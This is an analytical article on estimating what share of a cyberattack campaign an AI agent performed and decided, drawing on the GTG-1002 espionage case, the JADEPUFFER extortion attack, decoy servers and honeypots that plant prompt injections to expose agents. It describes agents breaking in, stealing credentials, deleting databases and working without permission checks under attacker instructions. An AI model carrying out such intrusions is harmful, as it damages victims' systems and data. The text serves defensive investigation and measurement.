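# How to measure the share of a malicious campaign that an AI agent performed and decided

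## Work done and decisions made as two separate quantities

Since 2025, companies that investigate computer intrusions have published estimates of how much of an attack an AI system carried out and how much people did. The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to target roughly thirty organisations, and that the AI executed 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work". To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of.

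Sources differ on what the 80 to 90 percent is a share of. In the web post that announced the report, Anthropic wrote of "the campaign". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, refers to "the effort involved in an intrusion", and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* refers to "intrusion activities". Help Net Security's headline, *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack*, gives only the top of the range. A campaign is all the work from choosing a goal and victims to using or selling the proceeds, and it includes a good deal that isn't tactical, such as deciding whom to spy on.

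All of these phrases also describe work and leave out who made the decisions. An AI system can do most of the work in a campaign while making few of the decisions, or the reverse.

### Agents, instructions and logs

An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal without anyone telling it each one. An action is a single operation on a computer system, such as running a command or reading a file. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of an agent. They quote OpenAI, which describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which describes systems where the model directs its own process and its use of tools. OpenAI's wording is about who does the work, while Anthropic's is about who directs it, a separate property that is harder to measure.

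The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the next task. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic described, the harness broke each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and carried results between sessions. Some harnesses are large. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured one attacker's instructions for an agent, which covered about 74 tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026).

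The operator is the person or group who sets an agent to work in a malicious campaign. An instruction is a message or standing file in which the operator tells the agent what to do. Instructions can be very loose. For example, one attacker typed directives such as "recon this", meaning roughly "find out what you can about this system", and left the rest to the agent.

That detail comes from logs, which are stored records of what a system did and when. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied his agents onto someone else's server. The owner found them and passed the files to researchers at OALABS, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. The logs contained the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' written reasoning and any policy violations. Investigators rarely get all of that,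 because a victim's logs normally cover only the activity that reached its machines, and the provider (the company that runs the model) holds the logs of the model's use.

### The stages of a campaign

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. Its current edition has 15 tactics, each a goal that an attacker pursues during an intrusion. With a stage added at each end, a campaign runs roughly as follows, though attackers often repeat or skip steps. ATT&CK's names are in brackets.

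1. Choosing a goal and a victim.
2. Gathering information about the victim and acquiring tools, servers or accounts (reconnaissance, resource development).
3. Getting into the network and running code there (initial access, execution).
4. Keeping that foothold and avoiding notice (persistence, stealth, defense impairment).
5. Extending access to further accounts and machines (privilege escalation, credential access, discovery, lateral movement).
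6. Controlling the compromised machines, collecting and removing data, or doing damage (command and control, collection, exfiltration, impact).
7. Using or selling the stolen data or access.

ATT&CK has no tactic for choosing the victim or for selling or using what was stolen, so a count based on its tactics leaves out the beginning and end of the campaign. In Anthropic's case, human operators chose the targets, and the investigators found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams. In the OALABS case, the agent put dollar values on the stolen data, but nothing in the logs confirmed that the attacker made money from it.

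The list of tactics also changes. In April 2026 MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics, as Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains. An agent that took part in every other tactic would have covered 13 of 14 tactics (93 percent) before the split and 13 of 15 (87 percent) after it, for the same behaviour. MITRE's own entry on the espionage campaign avoids this problem because it gives no percentage and instead lists the techniques for which the attackers used Claude.

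### Performing and deciding

The performed share of a campaign is the part of its work that the agent carried out. The decided share is the part of its decisions that the agent made. A decision point is a moment when the campaign could have gone more than one way and someone or something chose which.

Suppose an operator picks a company to attack, writes out 1,000 commands and has an agent run them in order. If commands are the unit of work, the agent did 100 percent of the work and made none of the decisions.

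Now suppose a different operator asks an agent to find a company to rob. The agent runs ten commands, compares the results and names one. The operator then breaks in by hand, typing another 990 commands, so the agent performed 1 percent of the work. Suppose also that the campaign had five decision points: which victim to target, how to get in, how far to go once inside, what to take and what to do with it. The agent decided one of the five, so its decided share is 20 percent. Even that looks low, because the other four choices only arose once the agent had picked the victim.

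Real cases are more mixed, and it is easy to wrongly infer one share from the other. The security researcher Snorre Fagerland described a hacker who used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites with instructions of fewer than 100 characters each, according to Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions*. The agents worked for an average of about 23 hours on each site they breached. This is good evidence that they performed a high share of the work, but weaker evidence about decisions, since the hacker could have chosen each victim and named it in fewer than 100 characters.

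An investigator usually can't tell from the actions alone who made the decisions. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an interview study on detecting AI systems that have escaped control, reports that autonomous and human-directed AI look almost identical at the level of single actions, such as the response to a blocked connection. The evidence is thin, resting largely on one interviewee's account of current security operations, but the finding is plausible because a command has the same effect on a server no matter who chose it. To find out who chose it, an investigator also needs the instructions the AI was given.

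### Automation and autonomy

Roboticists have long drawn a similar distinction between automation and autonomy. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) defines automation as executing predefined tasks without human intervention, and autonomy as adapting actions to reach a goal in situations that the system's designers never explicitly programmed. A factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times without supervision is automated but not autonomous, because it has no choices to make.

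A script in a cyberattack can perform nearly all the work without making any decisions. It can test ten thousand machines overnight with nobody at the keyboard, but its author chose beforehand what it would do on meeting an obstacle. Defenders also use scripts this way. According to *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, security teams already use software to execute scripted responses to alerts, while human analysts judge which alerts are real and which remedy is best.

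Mayoral-Vilches mainly criticizes marketing claims about autonomy. His chief example is XBOW, an AI system for finding security flaws that its makers advertised as "fully autonomous" and needing no human input, although company staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. He argues that a person who can veto the system at any point is part of the decision. He works on a competing tool, so he is not neutral, but XBOW's own account describes the review step. His rule justifies rejecting the word "fully", but it is less useful for calculating the AI's share because it treats an operator who studies every proposal the same as one who approves everything unread.

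One part of an attack system can also make the decisions while another does the work. Symantec's researchers described the model in the agent they captured as "a reasoning engine that plans and drives the attack", while ordinary software modules did the scanning and the break-ins. This is close to the opposite of the script. It is evidence only of the agent's design, because the researchers caught it with a decoy server that never ran the attacker's tools.

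News reports tend to use "automated" and "autonomous" as synonyms. In November 2026 Google described a system named exploit_agent, which found flaws in widely used software and exploited them with no human in the loop. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) called the attack automated, while Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* called it autonomous. "Autonomous" fits better under Mayoral-Vilches's definitions, because nobody had specified in advance which flaws the system would find or how to exploit them. Neither word specifies who picked the victims. Google concluded from the hackers' server that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that a person chose the kind of target, but an agent choosing for itself could have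 produced the same list.

### Who wants the figure

*BlueSTAR* argues that leaving higher-level judgements to human analysts was sound while attacks moved at human speed. For defenders, a high performed share is a sign that an attack may be fast and high in volume. If the decided share is also high, the attack may change course when a defence blocks it, without pausing for the operator to think.

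Providers use such findings to detect later campaigns. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, improved its detection tools and used the attack pattern to inform its policies on cyber harm. Knowing which decisions the operators kept for themselves helps with detection, because a person has to return and type something at those points.

Prosecutors care far more about decisions than about work. Liability under the main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). An operator who chose the victim would presumably gain little by showing that an agent ran 99 percent of the commands. Cases in which no malicious operator ordered the attack are harder, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that existing law may have no clear-cut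 answer for them. California has since sued OpenAI over its agents' intrusion into the software platform Hugging Face during testing, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

Some readers want to use the figure as evidence of what AI could do without human involvement. This matters because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, full automation would remove the bottleneck of human labour and let attackers work at much greater scale. The report, published in February 2026, stated that no real-world end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system was known, but Google's November claim has since made that statement out of date. A performed share of 90 percent is weak evidence of what AI could do alone, because it does not show whether people did the remaining 10 percent out of caution or because the agent could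 not.

### Unit, denominator and evidence

An investigator who reports an agent's share of a campaign has to state what was counted, because commands, hours and decisions give different answers for the same campaign. In the invented case where the agent picked the victim, its share was 1 percent by commands and 20 percent by decisions. If its search took one day and the operator's break-in took seven, its share by time was 12.5 percent.

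The figure also needs a denominator, with a statement of which stages it covers, whether it includes targets the attackers failed to breach, and what activity could not be observed. The campaign Anthropic reported had roughly thirty targets and only a handful of confirmed intrusions, so including the failed attempts could change the figure a great deal. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. Anything the operators did by other means would add to the total without appearing in the company's records.

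The last requirement is to state which records the investigator used and whether anyone else can check them. One critic quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that little of the information in Anthropic's report was verifiable. He was mostly objecting to missing technical details that other defenders could have searched for in their own networks, but his complaint also applies to the percentage, because Anthropic named the kinds of data behind its estimate without publishing any of the counts. Even a statement that met all these requirements could leave out who chose the targets, as in this example: "The agent ran 870 of the 1,000 commands in the provider's logs, from first access to the removal of data, across all thirty targets."

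## The records investigators work from, and how they recognise an agent's actions

Investigators estimate an agent's share of a campaign from whatever records they can get from the provider's logs, the attacker's own machines, the victim's logs, and decoy systems that researchers set up to attract attackers. They need a record of actions to measure the share the agent performed, and they also need the operator's instructions to measure the share it decided. Often nobody has told them that an AI was involved, so before counting anything they have to work out whether an agent, a script or a person was acting.

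### Provider logs

While an agent works, the harness sends the model an instruction, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. The harness runs the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can store all of these messages with timestamps. Its logs then contain the instructions, actions and results, which are most of what an investigator needs to measure either share.

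Provider logs can also expose parts of a campaign outside the model. In 2025 an Iranian group asked Gemini, Google's AI model, for help with a script that contained the group's encryption keys and the addresses of its control servers. According to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, those details made it possible to disrupt the group's wider campaign.

The same group used Gemini to develop malware, a use that this kind of record captures only partly. When a model only writes code, the log contains the code but doesn't show whether anyone used it, because the provider sees results only when the harness sends them back.

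It can also be hard to tell who wrote an instruction. When a harness hands out the tasks, as in Anthropic's espionage case, a task written by software can look much like one typed by a person. An investigator who treats every incoming message as human will overstate the operator's involvement. Operators also lie to models about who they are and what the work is for, so their claims in the log may be false.

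The most serious limitation, which Anthropic acknowledged, is that the logs omit anything the operator did by hand, with ordinary software, or with a competitor's model.

### Files from the attacker's machines

An attacker's machine can hold tools, settings and stolen data together. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is the original account of exploit_agent, the automated flaw-finding system. Google found the system on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and data) that was open to the internet.

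Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) lists what the server held besides the AI system, including data stolen from victims and scripts for other parts of an intrusion, such as password guessing. A comment in a configuration file labelled the keys for the AI services "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Otto adds that the file had instructions for its user to enter the keys there and not in a chat. These comments are good evidence of what the operator wanted the system to do, and they suggest that a person had to set it up.

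They are weaker evidence of what the system did. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the attacker had compromised, or establish that the stolen data was obtained with an exploit the system wrote. The data could also have come from the password-guessing scripts on the same server. Finding AI-written attack code also does not prove that the code works. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online.

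Google may have better evidence than it published. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, told Information Age that the attacker had automated the process up to and including unauthorised access to organisations (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*). In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described a system "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in". Costello's wording fits the published evidence better, because it describes the system's design and leaves open whether the break-ins succeeded.

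To connect a particular exploit with a particular victim's data, an investigator would need a record of the system's individual runs. OALABS had such a record because the low-skilled attacker it studied left agent sessions behind. Both discoveries depended on the operator's carelessness. Google's analysts also wrote that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The cases investigators can study in this detail are therefore probably noisier and clumsier than average.

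### Victim logs

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig published *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), which analyses an extortion attack using activity that Sysdig recorded on a machine under attack. The paper names the attacker JADEPUFFER and describes "a complete extortion operation driven end-to-end" by a language model. The attacker entered through an internet-facing server that ran software for building AI applications. From there it reached a separate database server, where it encrypted stored settings, deleted databases and left a ransom note.

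Sysdig captured more than 600 short programs that the attacker sent to the first server. Clark could therefore see the code, the order of the actions and the time of many of them. An ordinary victim would rarely have such detailed records. Clark mentions "planted" text and a file written "inside the jail", which suggests that the first server was a decoy, although he never calls it one.

Even this unusually full record contained none of the operator's instructions. Clark writes that Sysdig had "no visibility into JADEPUFFER's system prompt", meaning the standing instructions that the operator gave the model. The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that is a standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation and appears many times in language models' training data. It is also a working address that has received about 46 bitcoin over its history. Either the model reproduced the address from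 memory, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator supplied an address that happens to match the example. Without the operator's instructions, Clark could not tell which. The victim's records therefore don't show who decided where the money would go, which is one of the basic decisions in an extortion scheme.

The attack on the database server had a similar gap at the start. The attacker logged in with an administrator's password that Sysdig had not seen it steal, so the operator may have provided the password along with the target. Sysdig later stated that a human had chosen the target and set up the infrastructure, but these early decisions left no trace in the programs it captured. "End-to-end" can therefore describe, at most, the part of the campaign that began once the agent was running.

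Other investigators have not had a chance to correct the account. The security company Brandefense (2026) noted in an article it updated in October that no government agency or independent authority had confirmed the incident.

### Decoys

Security researchers have long used decoys, or honeypots, that look vulnerable but exist only to record what attackers do. Most imitate a possible victim, but Symantec's imitated an unprotected AI service, which attackers look for when they want to use a model at someone else's expense. This kind of decoy receives instructions, because attackers who believe it is a model have to tell it what to do.

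In the summer of 2026, an attacker sent the decoy their entire working prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). This gave Symantec the kind of instructions that Sysdig lacked, including an order to run tools without asking permission and to keep looking for new targets.

The decoy never ran the attacker's tools, so it did not produce a record of an attack. The most widely repeated figure from the case, that the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval, is easily mistaken for such a record. Arab 48's *قراصنة يستهدفون نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي لتحويلها إلى أدوات للهجمات الإلكترونية* (2026) states that the operators had set this number as a limit and that nobody had shown the agent carrying out that many operations. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* opens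 by stating that the agent deployed cryptocurrency miners, stole credentials and recruited other AI systems, but these were its instructions. The article also acknowledges that Symantec did not report how many victims the agent had compromised.

The limit is useful evidence about decisions because it shows that the operators intended the agent to work for a long time without checkpoints. It can't be used to measure the share of the campaign the agent performed, which requires a count of completed actions. The agent's long list of tools can't be used for that either. The prompt's summary listed only a handful of them, and the decoy could not show which ones the agent would have used.

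The decoy also recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from attackers looking for AI services, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. The total measures interest in stealing access to AI, and most of the requests are unrelated to this agent. A day after the prompt arrived, a different address sent the decoy a script for installing mining software. Mining fits the agent's instructions, but this is only modest evidence that the same operator sent both the prompt and the script.

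### Speed

A high request rate rules out a person working by hand, because nobody can type and read several requests a second for hours. But it doesn't distinguish a language model from an ordinary script, which can send thousands of requests a second. Scripts were attacking computers at that pace long before language models existed. Anthropic's November 2025 report nonetheless treats the tempo of the espionage campaign as proof that an autonomous model was at work.

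Scripts also account for most of the fast traffic that decoys receive. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company, runs tens of thousands of decoys that record nearly 2 billion malicious interactions a day, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Investigators who identified agents by speed alone would wrongly attribute a large part of that traffic to AI.

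Anthropic had an advantage over most investigators because it already knew from its own logs that the attackers were using Claude. It only had to show that Claude was working without a person directing each step. The rate of requests is good evidence that software did most of the work, but much weaker evidence that Claude decided what work to do. A script could have sent Claude a prepared list of narrow requests at the same rate, leaving it few choices.

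Suspected agents are sometimes fairly slow. One of AWS's decoys posed as a server that offers tools to AI systems, and a suspected agent carried out 94 actions on it in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. In another case, summarised by daily.dev, a researcher's decoy website received 58 requests in 19 minutes, about one every 20 seconds. A script could have sent either set in a few seconds, but a model takes longer because it has to read each result and write the next command. A very high request rate may therefore point more to a script, or to many agents running in parallel, than to one agent choosing each step.

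Total duration is also hard to interpret because agents write their own scripts. Morris's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours. That time includes both building the tools and running them, so it doesn't show how much of the campaign the model was directing as it happened.

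### Commentary and names

JADEPUFFER's programs were full of plain-English comments explaining what each step was for and which databases were most valuable to destroy. Clark argues that language models annotate throwaway code this way by default, while people don't. The comments are reasonable evidence that a model wrote the code, but they don't establish that a model chose to run it. A person could have asked a chatbot for each program and run it by hand, or a model could have written the whole set in advance as a script.

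The comments in the attacker's code are not always true either. According to one comment, the attacker had backed up the victim's data to an outside server before deleting it. Clark found no evidence that any data had reached that server, and he treats the comment as the agent's unverified claim. An investigator who counted the theft as a completed action would have been relying on that claim.

An attacker's stated identity is even less reliable, because programs that visit websites usually identify themselves by name and can use any name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets* reports that the security company Cequence blocked 37,917 visits in six months from bots that used AI agents' names while searching for keys and other secrets. Of the visits made under the names of the AI company Perplexity's agents, 63 percent involved such searches. Cequence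 cautioned that the names were self-reported, so the figure did not show that Perplexity was behind the visits.

### Adaptation to errors

Clark's best evidence is how the attacker responded to a failed login. At 19:34:36 UTC it tried to log in with an administrator account it had just created, and the login failed. Twelve seconds later it tested two possible explanations at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent a 15-line program that deleted the account and rebuilt it by a different method, and at 19:35:18 the login worked.

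This recovery is not conclusive on its own, because a careful programmer could have anticipated a failed login and written a fallback. But Clark found several corrections, each matching a different problem. After a server replied in an unexpected data format, the next program could read that format, and after a deletion failed because of links between databases, the next attempt dealt with the links. A script could do this only if its programmer had prepared for each problem, which is less likely the more unusual and varied the errors are.

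Adaptation is therefore better evidence of a model than speed is. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* likewise contrasts traditional bots, whose behaviour is limited and deterministic, with agents that adapt to different situations. People also adapt, so an investigator still needs the timing to rule out a human operator. Clark argues that a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find its cause and write the correction.

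That argument is persuasive for a person working alone, but someone with a chatbot open could paste in the error and send back the model's answer in about half a minute. Doing this for most of 600 programs would be tedious, so it probably doesn't explain the whole attack, but it could explain any single correction. In that case, the model would still have come up with the fix, and the person would have carried it out. The table compares how well the signs fit each explanation.

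| Who or what acted | Several actions a second, sustained | Explanatory comments in throwaway code | New fixes for varied errors within a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Ordinary script | Yes | Only if a model wrote it | Only for errors its author foresaw |
| Person relaying a chatbot's answers | No | Yes | Possible, but hard to keep up |
| Agent | Sometimes, especially with many in parallel | Often | Yes |

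The suspected agent on AWS's decoy showed a similar pattern. It tried five ways of removing the fake data and changed its method after each failure. It had also read a list with no public documentation and, within 348 milliseconds, picked out a tool that supplied fake login details. That is too fast for a person reading the list, but a script that searched it for a word such as "credentials" could have been just as quick. The changes of method are harder to explain with a script, though someone could have programmed a sequence of five attempts. AWS claimed only "moderate confidence" that it had seen an autonomous agent, which seems about right.

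### Decoys that test for a language model

Some researchers have built decoys that provoke a response from attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) modified a decoy server that accepts remote logins by adding prompt injections, which are pieces of text that a language model may read as instructions. A conventional script cannot understand this text and carries on as before, but an agent may follow the instructions and so reveal that it can read them.

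A person could also read the injected text and follow it, so Reworr and Volkov analysed response times as well. The injections separate models from scripts, which can't understand the text, and the response times separate models from people.

In a trial run of a few weeks, the decoy recorded 800,000 hacking attempts and six potential AI agents, or about one in 133,000. The project continued, and Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* page later showed 16,629,593 interactions. That rate is a poor estimate of how common agents are today, because it dates from 2024 and agents have since become far more capable. It could also have been too low at the time, because an agent that ignored the planted text would have passed as a script. The six were only "potential" agents, and Reworr and Volkov had no operator's records to check them against.

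The decoy website that received 58 requests used a similar method, with planted text and fake login details in its pages. According to daily.dev, the visitor extracted the fake details, switched between several tools and changed strategy partway through. Its requests came in bursts with what the researcher called "sawtooth" timing, which would fit a model pausing to work out its next step and then sending several requests together. But all 58 requests came through one exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. Many users share each exit point, so the requests may not all have come from one attacker.

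JADEPUFFER also appears to have responded to planted text. Clark reports that it took an action that made sense only if something had understood the text, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. This could be stronger evidence of a model than the 31-second recovery, because a script's author could hardly have prepared for text that Sysdig had written. Clark describes neither the text nor the action, so outsiders can't check the claim. Sysdig has a good reason to keep these details secret, since attackers could use them to learn to avoid the test.

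*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a paper from the 2025 USENIX Security conference, extends the approach to 15 techniques, including fake credentials aimed at language models and traps that catch an agent in a loop. Most of the techniques don't use prompt injection. In the researchers' tests, they protected all 11 practice machines. Those tests measured whether the techniques stop agents. To identify agents, an investigator also needs to know how often a script or a person would set off the same trap.

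### Several models, stolen accounts and local models

Campaigns that use more than one model split the best record investigators have. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 actions. Agents running on one provider's model carry out 500, agents on a second provider's model carry out 300, and an agent on the operator's own computer carries out 100. The operator does the last 100 by hand, so the performed share is 90 percent.

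The first provider has logs of 500 actions, all performed by agents, so the agents' share in its records is 100 percent. If it obtained the victims' logs and assumed that people had performed every action missing from its own, it would calculate a share of 50 percent. Neither figure comes from a counting error. To reach 90 percent, investigators would need to combine both providers' logs with the victims' and find a way to recognise the local agent's actions.

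When an attacker uses a stolen account, the provider still has the messages, but under the name of someone who had nothing to do with the attack. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, dealt with several such thefts in 2026. Help Net Security reports that in one of them, a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours. Underground shops also resell stolen access, so one account might contain requests from its owner and from several unrelated criminals. An investigator has to separate these requests by sender before counting them, and banning the account does little to identify the operator.

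Attackers can also hijack a model that a company runs on its own servers. Any log of their instructions then belongs to that company, which may not have kept one or noticed the intrusion. Symantec observed that using a hijacked system keeps the attackers anonymous and avoids a provider's bans.

A model running on the operator's own computer leaves no provider log. Google found that exploit_agent connected to local models as well as commercial ones, so even complete logs from every provider might not have recorded all of its work. Unless investigators find the operator's machine, they have only the victim's logs and must infer the agent's part from its timing, its code and its response to errors.

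## Counting the work the agent performed

To calculate a performed share, an investigator gives every action in the campaign a weight, adds up the weights of the agent's actions, and divides by the total for all actions, whoever carried them out. If wᵢ is the weight of action i, then:

performed share = (sum of wᵢ over the agent's actions) ÷ (sum of wᵢ over all actions)

If every action has a weight of 1, this is a simple count. An investigator can also weight actions by how long they took, or by how long a person would have needed for them. Suppose an agent maps a victim's network, the operator breaks in by hand, and the agent then sorts the stolen files. With the invented numbers below, the agent's share of this campaign could be from 40 to 98 percent, depending on the weights.

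| Weight | Agent maps the network | Operator breaks in | Agent sorts the files | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 8,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 98% |
| Commands | 80 | 20 | 100 | 90% |
| Tasks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Elapsed time | 1 hour | 3 hours | 1 hour | 40% |
| Time a skilled human would need | 7 hours | 3 hours | 50 hours | 95% |

A request is one message that a program sends to another computer. One command that starts a network scan can send thousands of requests, so a count of requests mostly measures scanning.

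Commands are easier to check against logs, but counting them gives an agent more credit for working in small steps. An agent that opens ten folders one at a time gets ten times the credit of an agent that writes one short script to open them all. Irrelevant commands also raise the agent's share, even though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists "executing irrelevant commands" among the failures that keep AI systems from completing long attacks.

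Counting tasks avoids this, but the result depends on how the investigator divides up the work. "Breaking in" could be one task or five.

Measuring work by elapsed time gives a slower agent a larger share for the same work. If a faster model mapped the network in six minutes instead of an hour, the agent's share in the example would fall from 40 to 27 percent. The investigator also has to decide whether to count ten agents running in parallel for an hour as one hour of work or ten.

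The time a skilled human would need is the best measure of how much labour the agent replaced. It is also the hardest to establish, because it has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on which tools the human is assumed to have. For example, a human attacker would map a large network in minutes with free software rather than by hand. Weighting work by human time can also credit an agent with work no human attacker would have bothered to do, such as reading every stolen file. The measure works best if the investigator assumes a human with ordinary hacking tools and also publishes a plain count of commands, so that others can check at least the count.

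### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The 80 to 90 percent figure comes from an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and investigated over the next ten days. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002. The group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

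Each attack began when an operator entered a target. The harness then ran Claude, often against several targets at once. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and reported its findings. Once the operators approved, it broke in, collected login details and tested which systems they opened. It then searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. Throughout, it kept written notes so that the work could resume after a break or pass from one operator to another. The operators approved the next stage at a few checkpoints.

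Anthropic inferred from the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity that Claude performed 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical work". It published no counts and did not explain how it weighted different tasks or turned these observations into a percentage. Calculating the percentage also requires knowing how much work humans did, and Anthropic could observe only the part of that work that passed through Claude.

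Anthropic's web summary first gave the attack's peak speed as thousands of requests per second. A day later the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second", which is slower by a factor of hundreds. It did not change its estimate of 80 to 90 percent. The error may have been only in the summary, but an outsider cannot tell whether it affected the estimate without seeing the underlying counts.

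The full report also puts the human contribution at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort", which is what remains after subtracting the AI's 80 to 90 percent from 100. But the AI's figure is a share of tactical work, so the two should add up to 100 only if there was no other work. If the operators also chose targets and built the harness, their share of the total effort must have been higher than their share of the tactical work. Anthropic probably used the two phrases interchangeably.

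### Two timed examples

The closest thing to raw data in Anthropic's report is two examples that give times for the agent and the operators. Dividing the agent's time by the combined time gives the agent's share of the work, measured by elapsed time.

| Example | Agent | Operators | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 60 ÷ 70 = 86% | 240 ÷ 242 = 99% |
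| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 120 ÷ 140 = 86% | 360 ÷ 365 = 99% |

The lowest shares come from pairing the agent's shortest run with the operators' longest review, and the highest from pairing its longest run with their shortest review. If longer runs also took longer to review, the share would be between 95 and 97 percent in both examples. That is above Anthropic's range, so the operators may have done more in other parts of the campaign, or Anthropic may have used a different weight.

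Counting steps gives a lower result. In the first example, Anthropic lists 14 steps for Claude and two for the operators, which makes Claude's share 88 percent. In the second, it lists nine and two, which makes it 82 percent. Both fall within the published range, but this is probably a coincidence, because the shares depend on how finely Anthropic chose to divide Claude's work. It gave the operators the same two steps each time, reviewing the findings and approving what came next.

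The examples also leave out the time that people spent waiting or supervising. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the logs showed that the group mostly worked from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off. An agent that needed almost no supervision could have worked through the night, so the group may have wanted someone present while Claude was running. If so, counting only a few minutes of review would understate the human time. But runs of one to six hours also fit into a working day, so the operators could have started them in the morning and checked the results in the afternoon.

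### From "tactical work" to "the campaign"

Anthropic itself made the largest change to the denominator, before journalists retold the story. Its web summary replaced "tactical work" with "the campaign", which added choosing the victims and building the harness to the denominator, although the company's own account says people did both.

Press accounts again changed what the percentage was a share of. Fortune (2025) used the work done in the cyberattack. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) used "the intrusion lifecycle, from reconnaissance to data staging", which at least identifies the stages covered. According to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the AI both planned and executed 80 to 90 percent of the effort. That account adds planning, which involves making decisions and which Anthropic had largely attributed to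 the operators.

Anthropic's estimate covered a whole operation, in which the group apparently failed to breach most of its targets. Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 wording, "the effort involved in an intrusion", could lead a reader to picture one typical break-in instead.

Some accounts give only the top of Anthropic's range. SmartBrief's *The agentic shift* states that the agent conducted up to 90 percent of the campaign autonomously. "Up to 90 percent" is consistent with Anthropic's range, but would also be consistent with 50 percent.

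### Objections to the figure and Anthropic's reply

Several researchers objected that the figure might credit Claude with work that ordinary software did. The group relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available security tools, which Claude started and directed. If Claude runs a scanner that checks 10,000 addresses, an investigator could count one action by the agent, 10,000 actions by the agent, or one by the agent and 10,000 by ordinary software. Anthropic does not specify which it chose. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, similarly wrote on LinkedIn, in comments quoted by CyberScoop, that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". As The Stack noted, Anthropic did not name any of the tools, so outsiders can't work this out themselves.

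Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90 percent figure for a different reason. She told Live Science that chaining complex stages of an attack without human validation remains difficult, and that Claude's errors reportedly needed manual correction. She considered the case closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many parts of the account plausible but probably overstated. Neither had data that Anthropic lacked, so their doubts are informed judgements about what models could do in 2025 rather than a competing measurement.

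SmartBrief also describes an analysis on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's blog that called the volume of an AI's requests a misleading measure of autonomy. It argued that people had still supplied all of the strategic intent and critical decisions. This is a good reason not to call the operation 90 percent autonomous, but a weaker objection to a claim about tactical work alone.

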